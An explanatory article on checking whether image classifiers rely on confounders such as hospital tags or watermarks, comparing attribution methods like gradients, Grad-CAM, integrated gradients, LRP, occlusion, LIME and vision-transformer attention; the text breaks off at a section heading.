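# Checking whether an image classifier relies on a confounder by inspecting the image regions it uses

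## What a confounder is and why test accuracy does not reveal it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as a species of bird, or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and nobody writes down the rules they use. Developers supply thousands of labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. The developers then measure accuracy on images they had set aside. This procedure favours any rule that gets the labels right. If most of the diseased patients in the training data passed through a scanner that stamps a small tag into the corner of the image, a rule about the corner may do as well as a rule about the lungs and may be easier to learn.

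The tag in that example is a confounder, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The lungs are the core region, the part of the image that should determine the label. A model relies on the confounder if adding it to an image or removing it changes the model's output. One way to detect such a model is to compute which regions of an image drive the prediction and have a person, the reviewer, judge from those regions whether the model is sound.

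### One problem under several names

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) argues that "shortcuts", "spurious correlations" and "Clever Hans" behaviour are different research communities' terms for the same fundamental issue. Clever Hans was a horse that tapped out the answers to sums before German audiences in the early 1900s. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to tiny, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

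"Confounder" has an older and stricter meaning in causal inference, where it is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. Steinmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. A bird's build and abilities determine both where it lives and which category it belongs to, so they are the confounder in the causal sense. Much of the machine-learning literature instead calls the water in the background the confounder. Steinmann and colleagues prefer to keep the word for its causal meaning, but the looser use persists, and it suits image inspection because reviewers are looking for something in the picture.

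Whether a feature is a confounder depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be the core region and the bird would be the confounder. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore leave the final decision on whether a signal is spurious to domain experts.

For everyday objects, ordinary people can judge whether a feature the classifier uses is part of the object. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) defined core features as those that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that are likely to appear alongside it, such as fingers in pictures of a band aid. They took 232 classes from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, picked the five internal features that mattered most to a network's prediction of each class,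 and had five crowd workers judge each feature. By majority vote, the workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the exercise to all 1,000 classes, and 357 of them had at least one spurious feature among the five. Crowd workers would be much less useful for judging features in knee radiographs, which are less familiar to them than everyday objects.

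### A tag on 1,000 X-rays

Suppose a hospital supplies 1,000 chest X-rays, half from diseased patients and half from healthy ones. A tag appears on 95% of the diseased images and 5% of the healthy ones. A model ignores the lungs and classifies an image as diseased whenever the tag is present.

| Group | Images | Answer of the tag-only model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, with tag | 475 | diseased | 475 |
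| Diseased, without tag | 25 | healthy | 0 |
| Healthy, with tag | 25 | diseased | 0 |
| Healthy, without tag | 475 | healthy | 475 |

The model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly. On new images from the same hospital, tagged the same way, it will again score about 95%. But it has learned nothing about disease, and it misclassifies every diseased patient whose image lacks a tag.

A short formula gives its accuracy anywhere else. Let p be the share of patients who are diseased, s the share of diseased images with a tag, and t the share of healthy images with a tag. Then

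accuracy = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t).

At the first hospital, the accuracy is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.95. At a hospital that uses no tags, s and t are both zero, so the model always predicts "healthy" and its accuracy is 1 − p, or 50% if half the patients are diseased. In a screening population where one patient in ten is diseased, the same useless model would score 90%. Overall accuracy alone can therefore look reassuring even when the model is tested at a second hospital.

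A model that uses the lungs and is right 90% of the time at any hospital would score five points lower than the tag-only model on the first hospital's test set. A developer who chose between them by test score would wrongly choose the tag-only model.

### Why a random test split inherits the correlation

Developers usually check that a model has not merely memorised its training images by testing it on images set aside at random. Random selection makes the test set resemble the training set, including in how often tags accompany disease. If the developers hold back 200 of the 1,000 X-rays, they should expect about 100 diseased images, about 95 of them with a tag, and about 100 healthy images, about 95 of them without. Only about ten images will be diseased without a tag or healthy with one. The tag-only model makes all its mistakes on those ten, so its error rate is about 5%, which looks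 normal for a good classifier.

Collecting more images from the same place does not help, since 100,000 X-rays with the same tagging habits would only give a more precise estimate of the 95%. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) warn in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. They also trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. All three do well on test images with the same arrangement, so the score does not show which one the network uses. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to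 chance because it had learned to go by location.

An ordinary test set lacks this last step. Someone has to break the link between the confounder and the label, and they can do that on purpose only if they already suspect the confounder.

### Worst-group accuracy, and what it presupposes

Someone who suspects a confounder can measure its effect directly by grouping the images by both label and confounder, as in the four rows of the table, and computing the accuracy in each group. The lowest of these is called worst-group accuracy. For the tag-only model it is 0%, while the average accuracy is 95%.

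Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, ran nearly the same experiment on real networks. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, placing 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but 60.0% on the combination of bird type and background where it did worst. A rule that used only the background would have scored zero on that combination, so the network also used the bird. A model can therefore rely heavily on a confounder while still using the core region.

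That figure is from 2019, and methods that train against the confounder now do much better. Sagawa and colleagues' own remedy, Group DRO, minimises training error in the worst group instead of average training error. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that Group DRO reaches 91.4% accuracy in the worst group and 93.5% on average for the same bird images, which nearly closes the gap.

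However, Group DRO requires a label for every training image recording whether the bird stands in front of water or land. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared several correction methods under harsher conditions, with little data and a very strong confounder. They found that the need for such group labels limits many of the methods in practice, because labelling by hand is often infeasible. They also found that when the validation images carry the same correlation, too few of them belong to the rare groups to choose between models reliably. Defining the groups doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most of the methods it compared lost worst-group accuracy when the mix of species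 within a rare bird group shifted.

Worst-group accuracy therefore helps test for reliance on a confounder that someone has already identified. Inspecting the image regions a classifier uses is attractive because it might reveal unknown confounders.

### Encoding a feature is not relying on it

Researchers can also look for a confounder inside the network. They freeze the trained network and train a probe, a small second classifier, to predict the confounder from the numbers the network computes for each image. If the probe can distinguish tagged images from untagged ones, the network encodes the tag.

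It is tempting to conclude that the network uses the tag too. The authors of an influential study did reason this way about race. They found that networks could recognise patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which expert radiologists cannot do, and that a probe could recover race from networks trained only to detect disease. They took this as a sign that disease detectors were likely to build race into their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, objected to the inference with a toy case. Imagine a network that sorts coloured shapes by colour. Its internal features might carry no information about shape at all. They might carry both colour and shape while the final layer, which turns features into an answer, gives weight only to colour. Or the two might be so entangled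 that no weighting could separate them. A probe for shape fails in the first case and succeeds in both of the others, so its success cannot show whether shape affects the answer. Glocker and colleagues liken the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity: a negative result rules reliance out, and a positive one leaves the matter open. (Even the negative result assumes that the probe is powerful enough to find what is there.)

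Work on language models also suggests that a model can encode a property without relying on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes models trained on synthetic tasks for which a property was of no use. A probe could still extract that property from the models with high accuracy. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the researchers intervened separately on the internal features that a probe used and on those that the model's answer was most sensitive to. Many of the probe's features had little effect on the model's behaviour.

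Encoded information may still be harmful. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained disease classifiers on top of frozen chest X-ray networks, then erased most of the linearly recoverable information about sex, race and age and trained new classifiers. The new classifiers differed less between age groups in how often they called sick patients healthy. This suggests that the original classifiers had used some of the erased information, but because each round trained new classifiers, it is stronger evidence about what such classifiers tend to learn than about any single one. A probe without this intervention would have shown only that the information was present.

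### Visible or invisible, local or diffuse

How much a reviewer can hope to see depends on the kind of confounder, and two distinctions matter most.

Confounders differ first in whether people can see them. Anyone who looks in the correct corner of the image can see a hospital tag. The signal that lets a network recognise race in an X-ray is invisible even to specialists, and Geirhos and colleagues mention fine, high-frequency patterns in photographs that people can barely see. Some confounders fall in between. Adebayo and colleagues class a blurred background as non-visible, but a reviewer told to look for blur may well notice it.

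The second distinction is whether the confounder is confined to one part of the image. A tag is local, so a map of important regions can highlight it. Scanner noise or a colour cast covers the whole image, including the core region, so a map that highlights the lungs looks the same whether the network is using the lung tissue or the noise on top of it. Delzer and Bender note that overlapping features of this kind are hard to judge from a heatmap, and Singla and Feizi caution that their own method may miss signals with no spatial form, such as gender or race.

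Whether a confounder is visible is independent of whether it is local. A tint across a photograph is visible but diffuse, and a single pixel that gives away the label would be local but unseen. Inspecting regions works best on confounders that are both visible and local. Most published success stories involve this kind, including the copyright tag on horse photographs.

### The check in outline

The check begins with an attribution map, an image-sized grid of scores for how much each pixel or region contributed to the prediction. The reviewer compares the high-scoring regions with the core region. If they differ, the reviewer suspects a confounder and tests for it by editing the suspected feature and measuring whether the prediction changes.

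Delzer and Bender's example shows why the last step is needed. They trained a network to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones, using portraits with a watermark in the bottom right corner that was usually bolder when the person smiled. The core region is the mouth. In some of their maps, the watermark scores highly and the mouth hardly scores at all. In another, the mouth correctly counts towards "not smiling", but a bold watermark counts towards "smiling". A reviewer who saw only one or two of these maps could reach quite different conclusions about the network, depending on which ones they saw. Fading the watermark on the same portrait and running the network again would show how much the network's answer depends on the watermark.

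People often describe the first step as finding out what the network "attends to". This can mean finding regions with high attribution scores, which concern how much each region contributes to the output. It can also refer to attention weights, which exist only in networks with attention layers, chiefly the transformers now common in image work. A transformer cuts the image into patches, and its attention weights set how much one patch draws on another at a given stage. A patch can have a large attention weight at one stage and still make little difference to the final answer, because later stages may discard the information from that patch.

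## How a map of important image regions is computed

For each image x, a classifier computes a score S_c(x) for each class c and returns the class with the highest score. Software makes an attribution map by estimating how much each pixel affects one of these scores.

A pixel's "importance" to the score can mean local sensitivity, which is how much the score would move if the pixel changed very slightly. It can also mean the pixel's share of the output, where all the shares add up to the score, or the effect of removal, which is how far the score falls when a region is covered. For a linear score such as S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the distinction hardly matters, because the sensitivity to x₁ is w₁, and both its share and the effect of setting it to zero are w₁x₁. Deep networks are far from linear, so a region can matter a great deal in one sense and not at all in another.

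### Input gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest maps measure local sensitivity. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the network in the neighbourhood of an image I₀ by a linear function:

S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

Each entry of w is the slope of the score with respect to one pixel value. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute slopes during training, finds all of these entries in a single backward pass through the network. A colour pixel has three entries, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value, ignoring its sign. The result is a grid the size of the image, with high values where a tiny change to a pixel would change the score most.

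These maps tend to look like scattered specks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the slopes fluctuate too quickly to mean much at any single point. They shifted an image by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the slopes for a single pixel changed considerably along the way. Their remedy adds random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting maps:

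M(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ ∂S_c(x + noiseₖ)/∂x.

Smilkov and colleagues thought the maps looked best with noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. They inspected 200 images and found the smoothed maps more coherent than plain gradients, with highlights that sat more neatly on the object. These findings only concern how the maps look. They acknowledged that the specks in plain gradient maps might accurately show how the network works, and someone looking for a confounder has no reason to prefer a map just because it highlights the object. Smoothing also adds noise, because some of the noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts the proportion of this added noise as high as 12.6%.

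Gradients have another weakness, called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x produces the whole output. Similarly, if a hospital tag is so bright that a slightly dimmer one would give the same output, its gradient is zero.

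### Guided backpropagation

Most image networks contain many ReLU units, and the ordinary backward pass lets a gradient through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a condition: the gradient arriving from above must be positive too. In symbols, with z as the unit's input and g as the arriving gradient,

passed back = g if z > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0.

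Guided backpropagation removes the influence of neurons that lower the score. Its maps show crisp outlines of eyes and fur, but Springenberg and colleagues call the result an "imputed" gradient, not a true one. The map's values measure neither how sensitive the output is to each pixel nor how much each pixel contributes to it. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, note that the method can also miss inputs that count against the class.

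The sharp detail in guided backpropagation maps may not reflect what the model uses. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) gives a mathematical argument, backed by experiments, that the method partly reconstructs the input image, largely regardless of the class. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also describes it as not class-discriminative, meaning that it fails to pick out the object of the chosen class when an image contains several objects. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues made maps for one of the two kinds of object in a photograph and asked 43 crowd workers which one the map depicted. With guided backpropagation, the workers were right 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A hospital tag has sharp edges and high contrast, so it could stand out in such a map whether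 or not the model relies on it.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by measuring the gradient along a whole path instead of at a single point. The user picks a baseline x′, an image that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black one. The software then fades from the baseline to the real image, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average for each pixel by how far that pixel has moved:

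IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here F is the network's output and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). In the one-input example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the entire output.

The scores from integrated gradients always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, so each score is a share of the output relative to the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise developers to check the sum each time. On a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, the map concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions. The rims of the lesions had positive scores and the interiors had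 negative ones, which suggested that the network was using the boundaries.

Completeness is a weak guarantee, however, because a map that gave the entire total to one arbitrary pixel would also satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore argued from further axioms, and claimed that only the straight path always gives equal scores to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they derive the method from different sets of axioms. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), curved paths keep completeness and the other main axioms, except possibly symmetry. Different maps of the same prediction can therefore all add up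 to the correct total.

### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network passes the image through a series of layers, each of which produces a stack of grids called channels. A channel has high values wherever the image contains a certain pattern, such as fur or lettering. Grad-CAM works on these channels instead of the pixels, usually in the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are most complex but the network still keeps track of their position. Selvaraju and colleagues compute the map in four steps:

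1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every channel.
2. Average the gradients over each channel k to get one weight: αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Aᵏ is the channel and Z is its number of cells.
3. Add up the channels, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative totals to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by interpolation.

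Suppose one channel has weight 0.5 and a value of 4 in the corner where the tag is, and another has weight −0.2 and a value of 3 over the lungs. Multiplying each weight by its value gives 2 for the corner and −0.6 for the lungs. The ReLU changes −0.6 to 0, so the reviewer sees a bright corner and blank lungs.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse. In VGG-16, a standard network of the time, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. The interpolation in the last step makes the map look smooth but adds no detail. If a small tag is beside a shoulder, the map may show one warm patch over both.

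The averaging in the second step gives a channel the same weight everywhere, even if the score depends on it in only one place. If a channel responds to lettering and the network uses only the lettering in the bottom left corner, Grad-CAM will also highlight lettering in the top right. This would be a false alarm, because the model does not rely on that lettering.

Grad-CAM combines sensitivity (the weights) with how strongly each pattern is present (the channels), so its scores are not shares of the output and need not add up to a fixed total. Selvaraju and colleagues compared its scores with the effect of covering patches of 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254, which is higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation but still weak.

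A coarse map can be enough when the confounder is large. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added images of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy was 90% on what they describe as a more balanced test set, compared with the 82% they had reported for the first network.

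### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the pixels by working backwards through the network one layer at a time. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to the score. Each neuron then distributes its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each input contributed. If neuron j receives activations aᵢ through weights wᵢⱼ, plus a constant bⱼ, the basic rule is

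Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ, with zⱼ = Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ.

A neuron with relevance 6 whose two inputs contributed 2 and 1 passes 4 and 2 back to them. If the constants are zero, the pixel scores add up to the output, a property called conservation. Unlike completeness, conservation involves no explicit baseline, since the score itself is divided among the pixels. Nonzero constants absorb part of the relevance unless the rule prevents this.

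Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to find the copyright tag on horse photographs. They examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. For the neural network, the relevance lay on the horse and rider. For the other classifier, which used an older technique called Fisher vectors, the relevance lay mostly in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag.

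Some researchers question what LRP adds to the plain gradient. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that LRP reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input if all the units are piecewise linear, as ReLUs are. Shrikumar and colleagues add that the two are equivalent up to a scaling factor under the original LRP rules, without the adjustments for numerical stability. Gradient times input is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so the basic rule also misses saturated inputs. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image and propagates the differences, so a signal can get through even where the gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP and DeepLIFT because both methods can produce different maps for two networks that give identical outputs on every image but compute them differently.

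### Occlusion and LIME

The effect of removal is the easiest notion of importance to explain. Cover a region r of the image, run the network again, and subtract:

Oᵣ = S_c(x) − S_c(x with r covered).

Repeating this over a grid of positions gives a map. Shrikumar and colleagues trace the approach to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). It needs no access to the network's internals, but it is slow. A 14 × 14 grid takes 196 extra runs of the network, and covering each pixel of a 224 × 224 image separately would take 50,176.

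A finer grid can also give a worse map. Google PAIR's interactive article *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022) shows this with a cat-or-dog classifier that has learned to associate a watermark in the bottom left corner with cats. Covering the corner with a large box changes the network's answer from cat to dog. With small boxes, the corner no longer stands out in the map, because each box hides only a fragment of the watermark and the rest is enough for the network to still answer cat.

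LIME, which Marco Túlio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, gets around this by hiding several regions at once. It divides the image into patches of similar colour and texture, hides random subsets of them, and records the score each time. It then fits a linear formula,

score ≈ w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Versions of the image that are close to the original usually count for more in the fit. The coefficients wᵢ form the map, so a patch's score is roughly its average effect across many combinations. A faint tag that falls into the same patch as the surrounding background will share a score with it. Sundararajan and colleagues also note that nothing guarantees that the altered images get far enough from the original to leave a flat region of the score.

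Both methods replace the part of the image they hide with something else, such as a black patch. If the training images had no such patches, the network's output may change because of the patch itself.

### A tag that duplicates the sign in the lung

A small example shows how far these methods can disagree. Suppose a model has two inputs: "lung", which is 1 if the lungs show signs of disease, and "tag", which is 1 if the hospital tag is present. The score for "diseased" is

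S = min(1, lung + tag).

Either input is enough for the full score. Take a diseased patient with a tag, so both inputs are 1 and S = 1.

Suppose a classifier's score is min(1, lung + tag), and the lung and tag inputs both equal 1. Their sum is 2, but the score stops rising at 1, so the gradient is zero for both. Removing the tag leaves min(1, 1 + 0) = 1, so occlusion also gives the tag an importance of zero, and the same is true of the lung. Shrikumar and colleagues used this kind of network to show that gradients and single removals can both miss inputs that the score depends on.

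Integrated gradients can start from a baseline where both inputs are 0. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the image, both inputs equal α and the output is min(1, 2α). The gradient for each input is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the input's total change of 1 gives each input an importance score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full output of 1.

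The relevance LRP assigns to each input depends on the network's constants. A network can compute this score as 1 − ReLU(1 − lung − tag). For the tagged patient, the ReLU unit outputs zero, so the whole output comes from the constant 1. Under the basic rule, that constant gets all the relevance, and the lung and tag get none. The same score can also be written as lung + tag − ReLU(lung + tag − 1). If the rule gives constants no share, the inputs receive 2 from the direct sum minus 1 from the ReLU unit. The remaining 1 is divided equally, so the lung and tag get 0.5 each.

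LIME can test four combinations of hidden and visible inputs. The score is 0 when both inputs are hidden and 1 in the other three cases. If LIME weights the four combinations equally, each input gets a coefficient of 0.5. If it gives much more weight to combinations close to the original, the case with both inputs hidden has little effect on the fit, and the coefficients shrink towards zero.

| Method | What it measures | Lung | Tag |
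|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Local sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, 15% noise | Local sensitivity, averaged nearby | about 0 | about 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | Altered gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, lung and tag as separate channels | Gradient weight times activation | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Share of the output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LRP, basic rule | Share of the output | 0 | 0 |
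| Occlusion, one input at a time | Effect of removal | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | Average effect of removal | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These numbers are all calculated correctly. Removing the tag doesn't change this patient's score, but the model still relies on the tag, because a healthy patient's score is 1 with a tag and 0 once it is removed. Methods can disagree about a confounder when it duplicates the true sign, as the tag does in the first patient.

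A score of 0.5 is also easy to misread. It reflects one convention for dividing shared credit between the two inputs, and doesn't mean that the classifier's score would halve without the tag. A path that turned on the lung first and the tag second would give the lung 1 and the tag 0. Reversing the order would swap these values but leave the total unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues concede a similar point about the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while a method that averages over every order of turning on the inputs splits it equally. They call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

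Duplication is normal in a biased dataset. In the hospital with 1,000 X-rays, 95% of the tagged images come from diseased patients, whose lungs should also show the disease. The tag would stand out under every removal method in the other 5%, which come from healthy patients, but a reviewer who picks tagged images at random would rarely see one. It therefore makes sense to look for these images deliberately, or to cover the suspected feature and the core region together as well as separately. In the example, removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0, which neither removal does alone.

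### Choosing the class

A map explains the score of one class, which the reviewer chooses. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with more than 99.99% confidence. The Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still highlighted the cat and the dog. The researchers presented this as a sign of robustness, but a reviewer who saw only those maps would think that the network was working well.

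To find a confounder, the reviewer needs the map for the class associated with it. Suppose a model has the score min(1, lung + tag) for "diseased" and a fixed score of 0.5 for "healthy". On a healthy patient, the tag raises the "diseased" score from 0 to 1 and changes the decision from "healthy" to "diseased". The map for "healthy" is blank because that score does not depend on the image. If the tag also lowered the "healthy" score, Grad-CAM's final ReLU would tend to hide this negative effect. A map made from probabilities instead of raw scores would respond to the tag for both classes, since raising one probability lowers the other, but it would also mix evidence for one class with evidence against another. Simonyan and colleagues avoided probabilities for this reason when they generated typical images of a class.

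A map is often computed for the predicted class, but that can be the wrong class to explain when checking for a confounder. A model that relies on tags will tend to classify untagged patients as healthy, so the reviewer sees a map for "healthy" on an image that has no tag to highlight. Google PAIR's cat-and-dog example contains a similar case. When only half the cat pictures in the training data had watermarks, the network misclassified many unmarked cats as dogs, but very few of the maps highlighted the corner where the watermark would have been. The missing watermark is a likely cause of these errors, but Google PAIR notes that the network may simply have learned cats poorly.

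A reviewer who doesn't know the confounder also doesn't know which class it goes with, so must compute a map for every plausible class. Alternatively, the reviewer can use a method from Selvaraju and colleagues, who reverse the sign of the gradients in Grad-CAM to highlight the regions that count against the chosen class.

### Choosing the baseline

Integrated gradients score each pixel relative to a baseline image, so a pixel that already has the baseline's value gets a score of zero. With a black baseline, black lettering never shows up in the map. Air-filled lungs are dark on an X-ray, so this baseline also tends to lower the scores of much of the core region, but not the score of a white tag, which differs most from black.

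Using the average training image as the baseline can hide the classifier's reliance on a confounder. In the hospital example, half the images have a tag and half show disease, so the average image has both the tag and the lung sign at half strength. Its score is min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, the same as for the tagged patient. With no difference in score to divide between them, both inputs get zero instead of 0.5.

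Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a baseline by deciding what one wants to measure differences against, and sometimes using several. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that, with random baselines, completeness means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. A natural baseline for investigating a suspected tag is the same X-ray with the tag painted out. All the credit then goes to the tag's pixels, and their scores add up to the effect of removing the tag.

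### Choosing signs, colours and a threshold

Each colour pixel has three raw scores, one per colour channel, which can be positive or negative. If a pixel scores +0.4 for red, −0.4 for green and 0 for blue, adding the scores gives 0, and the map would leave the pixel blank. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value instead, which is 0.4 here, so their map would highlight the pixel.

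Absolute values also hide whether a region counts for or against the class, but Smilkov and colleagues found that they gave clearer maps for gradients on everyday photographs. A dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign, so the sign is a poor guide to whether the ball supports the class. The sign is easier to interpret when the scores are shares of the output. Sundararajan and colleagues coloured positive scores green and negative scores red in the retina maps. If a tag counts against "healthy", this display shows it in red, while a display of only positive scores leaves it out.

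Some maps show each pixel's score multiplied by the pixel's value. Smilkov and colleagues warn that a sharp edge in the image can then produce a sharp edge in the map even where the scores have none. If black is stored as zero, black pixels are also zero in the map, so when a network correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the map omits the ball.

A few pixels often have far higher scores than the rest, so if the colour scale runs up to the highest score, the map can look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the scores at the 99th percentile, which makes more of the map visible but can also make a small confounder less noticeable. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the top 1% is about 500 pixels. A tag of 20 × 20 pixels could fit entirely within it, and would look no brighter than the other hundred or so pixels at the cap, even if its scores were much higher. Many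 displays also rescale each map to its own maximum, so a map with a highest score of 0.001 looks as vivid as one with a highest score of 0.9.

A threshold turns the map into a highlighted region, and different rules can give quite different regions. Simonyan and colleagues started from the top 5% of pixels to outline objects. Such a rule always highlights something, even if all the scores are tiny. Selvaraju and colleagues kept pixels scoring above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. This is sensible for locating an animal, but it would discard a small bright tag whenever the lungs formed a larger piece. Google PAIR kept only the top 0.5% of pixels and counted how many fell inside a rectangle around the watermark. The count gives a single number for comparing many images, but someone has to suspect the watermark before they can draw the rectangle.

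## Attention weights in vision transformers

A vision transformer computes attention weights every time it classifies an image, so a reviewer can display them as a map with almost no extra computation. But the map can be a poor indicator of which patches affect the output.

### From patches to attention weights

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, which was then mainly a language architecture, to images with as few changes as possible. Their network cuts an image of H × W pixels into square patches with sides of P pixels, which gives

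N = HW/P²

patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with P = 16 gives 196 patches, each containing 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The network multiplies these values by a learned matrix to get a vector called a token, and adds another learned vector that encodes the patch's position. It also adds one extra token, the class token, which starts out the same for every image and picks up information from the patches as it passes through the layers. The final classification step uses only the class token.

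Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, followed by a small network that processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the existing token instead of replacing it, which is called a skip connection. ViT-Base, the smallest of the original models, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that work in parallel, for a total of 144 heads.

A head computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v from each token. The attention weight of token j for token i is

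aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head's output for token i is then a weighted sum of the values:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ.

An attention map for a classifier usually shows the class token's weights on the 196 patches, arranged in a 14 × 14 grid.

### Why a large weight can have a small effect

An attention head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. Suppose a head attends to only two patches, with a weight of 0.7 on the corner and 0.3 on the lung. The diagnosis depends on one number in the value vector, which is 0.1 for the corner and 2 for the lung. The corner then contributes 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the output, and the lung 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The corner is more than twice as bright as the lung in the attention map, although the lung contributes over eight times as much to the output.

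The formula also makes the weights for each token add up to one, so a head must assign weight to some tokens even when nothing in the image is useful to it.

After several layers, the token in the corner no longer represents only the corner, because attention has mixed in information from other patches. A large weight on that token in layer 8 could therefore pass on information about the lungs. Later layers can also leave a head's output unused, and other heads may supply the same information.

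### Attention rollout and class-specific relevance

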